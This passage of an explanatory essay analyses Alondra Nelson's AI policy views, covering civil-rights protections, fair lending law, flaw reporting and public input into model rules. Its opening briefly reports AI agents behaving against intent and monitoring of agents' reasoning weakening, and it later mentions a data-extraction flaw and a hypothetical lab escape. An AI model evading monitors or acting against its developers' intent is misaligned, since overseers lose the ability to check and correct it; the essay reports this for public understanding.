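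The British taskforce that Lazar and Nelson mentioned later became the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, states that "alignment is not solved". Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes don't. A common safeguard is to have one AI agent check another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening.

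Nelson could reply that this is the learned ignorance she complained about in Virginia. In *Field Theory* she also blamed secrecy and weak regulation for the opacity of AI. That is a good argument for delaying a release or opening a model to outsiders. But the outsiders would face the same technical problem, because the company doesn't understand the model either and so can't explain it to them.

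"Only" is too strong if "sociotechnical" means an alternative to technical research, because a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon reduces a danger even if no social scientist helped build it. If the word includes all good technical work, the claim becomes so broad that few people would dispute it. The most defensible reading is that technical work is necessary but can't limit the dangers by itself, since people also have to choose acceptable goals and make companies act on bad results. Lazar seems to have meant something like this when he opened the Stanford meeting by saying that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

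### Joining the two approaches

One argument for the combination comes from technical safety research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, and Simon Zhuang studied systems whose goals leave out some of what a person cares about. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the results eventually become arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system keeps sacrificing whatever the goal omits.

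If a video site's software maximizes the hours that people watch, it will keep promoting videos that teenagers stay up to watch, because each hour they watch instead of sleeping raises the score. Hadfield-Menell told the Stanford meeting that the same proof applies to a group in which each person cares about something different. If developers leave one person's concern out of the goal, that person ends up worse off than before. This gives engineers their own reason to include more people. The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent of each other, and members of the audience doubted that this holds for real systems. For instance, tired teenagers may watch fewer videos the next day, in which case maximizing the score would limit the damage.

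*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, cites Lazar and Nelson and offers fifteen proposals that draw on both traditions. Some are technical, such as making models' behavior easier to interpret and checking the models that predict human preferences. Others concern legal liability, support for whistleblowers, and the study of AI accidents in their social setting. The fourteen authors include Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Luke Thorburn, who had helped to write the critique of the two-camp picture. The agenda is good evidence that people from both sides can agree on research. However, it leaves out proposals to create public institutions or change corporate structures, because these did not involve new research. Nelson's concern with power and incentives would seem to require changes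 of this kind.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) go further by proposing to align AI and institutions together, using what they call thick models of value. A chatbot that faithfully pursues a company's goals will be bad for its users if those goals are bad for them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the simple view that the field includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, Nelson's work on chatbots is already AI safety research. The paper objects that safety researchers often describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems.

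### Who sets the research agenda

Even a well-combined research program could spend all its time on products that companies have already chosen to build. In March 2025 Nelson told Hendrix that she worried about research "being captured by trying to fix what the companies do". She still wanted researchers to check those products. She supported red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and the same day, she and about thirty others published a paper on how independent researchers could find and report flaws in advanced AI. She also wanted people to study questions that no company had set, such as what talking machines mean for our idea of humanity, or how technology could help feed people.

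Ahmed's account of the field partly supports her. Much AI safety research comes from the staff of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or from nonprofits that rely on money from the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its donations. People who work for a company can do honest research on its models, but they are less likely to ask whether it should be building them.

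Nelson cited DeepSeek as an example of fresh thinking, since its researchers had combined methods in ways others had not tried. Because DeepSeek is an AI company, the example shows that researchers can depart from American companies' methods, but it doesn't show that they can do without a company's money. The research she described to Hendrix would need another source of funds, which her ELSI proposal could provide if the public paid for it.

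## Civil rights, accountability and public participation

Nelson's most detailed account of what safety should include dates from eight weeks before ChatGPT. On October 4, 2022, the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the announcement that went with it, listed five protections that everyone in America should have:

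- Safe and effective systems: developers test a system before release and keep checking it afterwards, and they may have to withdraw it or never release it.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination, which means unjustified worse treatment because of traits such as race, sex or disability.
- Data privacy: a system collects only the data it needs, and people have a say in what happens to it.
- Notice and explanation: people know when an automated system is at work, and how and why it contributed to a result that affects them.
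- Human alternatives: people can opt out where appropriate, and can reach somebody who will fix a mistake.

Nelson told Stening that the name was deliberate. New technology doesn't change civil rights law or employment law, she said, and the point was "not that we need another bill of rights". Employers may not reject applicants for being Black, whether or not they use software to do it. On 99% Invisible she gave a second reason for the name. Americans adopted the original Bill of Rights to check the powerful government they had just created, and she thought powerful technology companies needed a similar check.

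The second reason goes further than the first. If existing rights are enough, courts and agencies only have to enforce them, but a check on a new kind of power may need new law. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) includes both ideas, noting that some of its protections were already law and others would need legislation. Nobody can sue under the Blueprint, and its legal disclaimer exempts any lawful activity by police or intelligence agencies. Nelson and her co-writers had said it was for, among others, fathers whom police wrongly arrested because of face recognition, but the police were free to ignore it.

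For someone who worries mainly about extinction, the first protection matters most. A developer who has to test a model, and may have to abandon it, could stop a catastrophe as well as a faulty benefits system. The other four protections do much less, since a right to opt out, for example, can't protect anyone from an engineered pandemic.

### A refused mortgage

Suppose a nurse applies for a mortgage and the bank's software turns her down. Under the Blueprint, the bank should have told her in advance that it used such software, and it should now explain the refusal. American law already required part of this in 2022. In many cases, lenders who refuse credit must give their reasons, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that a company could not escape this duty by using an algorithm it didn't understand.

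The explanation also has to be accurate. If the letter gives her income as the reason, but the software relied mostly on a debt belonging to another woman with the same name, she may work extra shifts for a year and be refused again.

Next, she needs a person at the bank who can see that the debt isn't hers, reverse the decision and correct the record. Having such a person on staff is not always enough. The Blueprint's drafters described a hospital where the software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. The patient found out why the system had denied her pain medication, but the doctors were afraid to override it, and she went without the medication.

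The nurse still couldn't tell from any of this whether the software treats Black applicants worse, because she has only her own letter. The software might approve 750 of every 1,000 white applicants but only 600 of every 1,000 Black applicants who are equally likely to repay. It could do this without using race, because a home address can carry much of the same information. The drafters wanted developers to look for such proxies, measure the gap between groups, and choose the model with the smallest gap. Human lenders can be unfair too. Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022 that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than equally risky borrowers. Online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had similar gaps on some loans and smaller ones on others.

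Lawyers distinguish deliberate discrimination from disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral hurts one group more without sufficient justification. Disparate impact matters more as software makes more decisions, because a program has no motives and its developers may not have intended to discriminate. Federal credit rules had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical analysis from a consumer law group. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule eliminating the test from July 21, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its own enforcement. It argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never allowed such a test, according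 to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. One critic hoped the courts would disagree.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that disparate-impact claims survive for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws still apply. If the nurse had wanted a car loan or a credit card instead, she might have had to prove that somebody meant to discriminate. Nelson was right that a new technology doesn't cancel old rights, but the current administration has weakened them.

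### Old laws, new laws and revisions

Nelson (2025) argued in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* that companies help make the law look out of date, disputing the familiar view that policy simply can't keep up with technology. Her example was Uber, which entered American markets where the rules for alternatives to taxis were unclear and argued that its app made it a new kind of business. She called this regulatory arbitrage, which means profiting by operating where the rules don't reach. Some governments pushed back. Uber and Lyft drivers in Utah faced fines until the companies met statewide requirements on background checks and insurance, and New York City's taxi licences held Uber off for a while.

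Companies create some legal gaps deliberately, as a business strategy. But not all the old rules were worth defending. New York's limit on taxi licences kept the number of cabs low, which served licence owners better than late-night passengers in Queens. Other gaps exist without any company creating them. No law specifically covered companion chatbots when they appeared.

Nelson proposes that governments apply existing laws, pass new ones where those fall short, and keep revising both. Applying existing law is the quickest option. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission explained how disability law covers hiring software, and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission began pursuing companies that used AI to deceive people. Other cases need courts or legislators to decide who is responsible. In a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, the plaintiffs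 argue that the company should count as an employer under discrimination law. Otherwise, an employer can blame the software, and the software company can deny responsibility because it didn't hire or reject anyone.

In AEI's *Regulating AI*, Bronwyn Howell objects that product-safety rules assume one company controls how a product comes to market, whereas an AI product may combine free software from one source with changes by another, for uses nobody has thought of. Colorado tried to address this with a 2024 law that gives duties to both developers and the businesses that use their systems. That answers part of Howell's objection, but neither group can test for a use it can't imagine. Nelson told 99% Invisible that she expected companies to plan only for obvious uses, such as fraud and fake sexual images, which have followed earlier technologies too.

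Nelson's model for revising AI policy is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gave its AI risk framework a version number, 1.0, as software developers do. The framework is voluntary, so revisions to it cause little conflict. Revisions to binding rules are more contested and can weaken them. Colorado's legislators, for example, postponed their AI law in August 2025, before it had taken effect.

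In her October 2023 Senate statement, Nelson rejected a pause and argued that there was already enough agreement to start. She listed seven points of "burgeoning consensus": AI systems should be safe and effective, protect privacy, come with notice of their use, allow people to opt out, not discriminate, and serve national security, and the United States should help set international standards for them. The first five largely repeat the Blueprint but omit its right to an explanation.

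People who agree that AI shouldn't discriminate may still disagree about what discrimination is. Nelson noted in 2026 that Texas had passed a law covering only intentional discrimination, which would do little for a borrower whose postcode counted against her. The best evidence for the consensus she describes comes from Republican states. A failed Oklahoma bill contained all five of the Blueprint's protections, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed a version with all five plus rules on deepfakes.

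### Buyers and outside testers

Governments can also set conditions on the AI systems they buy. Nelson told Green that governments have leverage when they make a purchase, and compared this to the promises governments made during the pandemic to buy vaccines if companies could develop them. An agency might offer to buy an AI system if it brings health information to more people. Nelson praised an order by California's governor that used state purchasing to promote civil rights as well as safety.

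Governments can easily waste the leverage they have as buyers. New York City paid for a chatbot that gave small businesses illegal advice, and a later mayor's administration had to get rid of it. Contracts can also tie a government to one supplier for years, which gives the supplier most of the leverage. And governments can use their purchasing power to reduce protections.

Outside testers depend less on a government's goodwill. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that Nelson mentioned to Hendrix in March 2025, is about researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's model. In 2023, for example, researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word forever, sometimes began to print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They warned OpenAI and waited ninety days before publishing. But researchers who find such a flaw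 may not know whom to tell, and may fear being sued or losing their accounts for breaking the company's terms of use.

Longpre, Nelson and their coauthors proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for researchers. They wanted companies to accept reports of many kinds of flaws and promise not to sue people who follow the rules. They also proposed a shared center that would send each report to every affected company, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. The security industry has handled software bugs in a similar way for decades.

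Of Nelson's proposals, this is probably the most useful to both sides of the 2023 dispute. A tester could use the same form to report a biased hiring tool or a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus. But companies would still decide whether to fix anything, and outsiders mostly see models after release, by which time a model that escaped control in the laboratory would already have done damage.

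### Do rules slow innovation?

Nelson rejects the usual objection that these measures would slow innovation. In *Three Fallacies*, a speech to heads of state at a dinner for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Nelson (2025) said that AI exists to serve people, not efficiency, and that its benefits will not arrive automatically. She also said that societies do not have to trade safety against progress, or rights against innovation. She called this "a false choice" and pointed again to catalytic converters, and to aviation rules that led to safer aircraft.

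The examples show that regulation can cause invention. Carmakers had little reason to clean their exhausts until the law required it. But buyers paid for the catalytic converters, and a list of successes leaves out the products that companies abandoned. In 1997, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer compared American manufacturing industries and found that higher pollution-control costs led to more spending on research, but little evidence that they led to more patents. Past cases are also an imperfect guide to AI. RAND examined four, including nuclear technology and genetic engineering, and found no perfect analogue.

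Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison, because data protection was on Nelson's list for Congress. In a 2022 working paper, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. It is hard to believe that all the missing apps were worthless, though some may have existed mainly to collect data, and few people would miss those.

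Another reply, which Nelson gave Green, is to reserve the word "innovation" for things that serve the public good, rather than whatever gets more people addicted to their feeds. On that definition, a rule against addictive feeds wouldn't reduce innovation, but only because she has changed what the word means. She could accept that there is a trade-off and still defend the rule. Drug trials delay good medicines, and most people accept the delay because the trials also keep out bad ones.

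### Asking the public

Nelson wants the public to help decide what AI is for, as well as to have protection from it. She told Stening that she didn't want to leave those decisions to "just a few experts", and told Hendrix that nobody should need a doctorate in computer science to have a say. The argument is sound if it concerns goals. An engineer knows better than a nurse how a lending model works, but has no special knowledge of how much privacy she should give up for a cheaper loan. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors: experts who police themselves are "never enough" to earn public trust. (Never is a strong word for three cases.)

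The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was Nelson's own attempt at public participation. It began in October 2021 with a *Wired* article that ended with a White House email address. Fewer people wrote in than her team expected. Everyone on the team also kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis, high school students and lobbyists. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Listening to the American People* lists six expert panels, 130 written responses to a request for information about biometric technology such as face recognition, and two listening sessions that drew about 300 people. One panelist was a tenant leader from a Brooklyn housing complex whose residents had fought their landlord's plan for face recognition.

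That was a serious effort by White House standards, but the participants were not a representative sample of the public. Many of the written responses came from organizations, including Google, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the people who came to a listening session presumably already cared about the subject. The staff then decided what went into the document. Nelson told Green that it contained nothing new to people in AI policy, but that it mattered because the White House was saying it.

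On 99% Invisible, Nelson asked who gets to weigh in on Anthropic's "constitution", the written principles that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic had already sought public input in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, turned the most widely supported ones into a public constitution, and trained a model on it. About half of the public constitution's ideas matched the company's own. In tests covering nine social categories, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than one trained on the company's version. It did about as well at language and mathematics.

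This result is evidence against the fear that public input makes a model worse. But it comes from one small model, and lower bias on a test doesn't show whether the participants would have approved of the model. Anthropic did not give them control of its products. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank different answers to difficult requests and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff proposed changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. One rejected change would have let the models write political messages tailored to particular groups.

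A thousand people is enough for a decent national opinion poll, but it is very few for a product that hundreds of millions of people around the world use every week. A group that makes up one percent of the population would have about ten members in such a sample. Larger samples would represent such groups better, but they wouldn't settle real disagreements. Anthropic's participants split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, and its researchers left such statements out. That produces a constitution most people can accept, but it leaves the company to decide the most contested questions.

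Voting raises another difficulty for Nelson in particular, because she is committed to both public participation and civil rights. The original Bill of Rights protects people from majorities as well as from officials. If most residents of a city want face recognition on every street, and the system keeps mistaking Black men for suspects, she has to choose between following the majority and protecting those men's rights. The Blueprint leans toward rights and calls for limits on surveillance that don't depend on a vote.

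The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI all asked for advice and kept the final decision. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, classed such consultation as tokenism in a 1969 article, because people can speak but can't make anybody act on what they say. OpenAI did at least disclose some of the advice it rejected, which lets others judge its reasons. A consultation can have more influence if someone commits to a decision at the end of it. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the law on abortion, and the government put the question to a referendum in 2018. No AI company has offered its users a comparable process.

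### After the Blueprint

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 drew on the Blueprint. It directed federal agencies to apply existing protections to AI and required companies to give the government information about their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Nelson conceded in her ridesharing essay that executive orders are vulnerable to being revoked, which is another argument for the federal laws she had asked for.

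By February 2026 the mood had changed beyond Washington too. The host who interviewed Nelson for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had joined Canada's task force on AI strategy and found that only four of its thirty members were focused on safety. Nelson thinks "deregulation" is the wrong word for what happened in the United States. She told 99% Invisible that the Trump administration kept changing tariffs, wanted $100,000 for a visa to bring in a foreign engineer, and had made taxpayers part-owners of Intel. She argued that companies that can cope with this can also cope with AI laws that differ from state to state. She is right that this isn't a free market, but a large company can absorb such costs more easily than the small competitors she wants to help.

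The Blueprint still has some uses. Nelson told Green that schools teach it and that Harvard Business School has made a case study of it. She calls it "civic infrastructure" because it shows people stuck in an automated phone menu that they are not unreasonable to expect to reach a person.

Parts of her plan for existing law have also survived. In August 2025, seven months after Trump took office, the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the commission, testing found the detector only 53 percent accurate on general text. The order barred Workado from making such claims without evidence. The commission was using an old power against unfair or deceptive business practices, much as Nelson had recommended. That power is limited, though, because a company that promises nothing about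 safety is harder to accuse of deception than one that makes detailed promises and breaks them.
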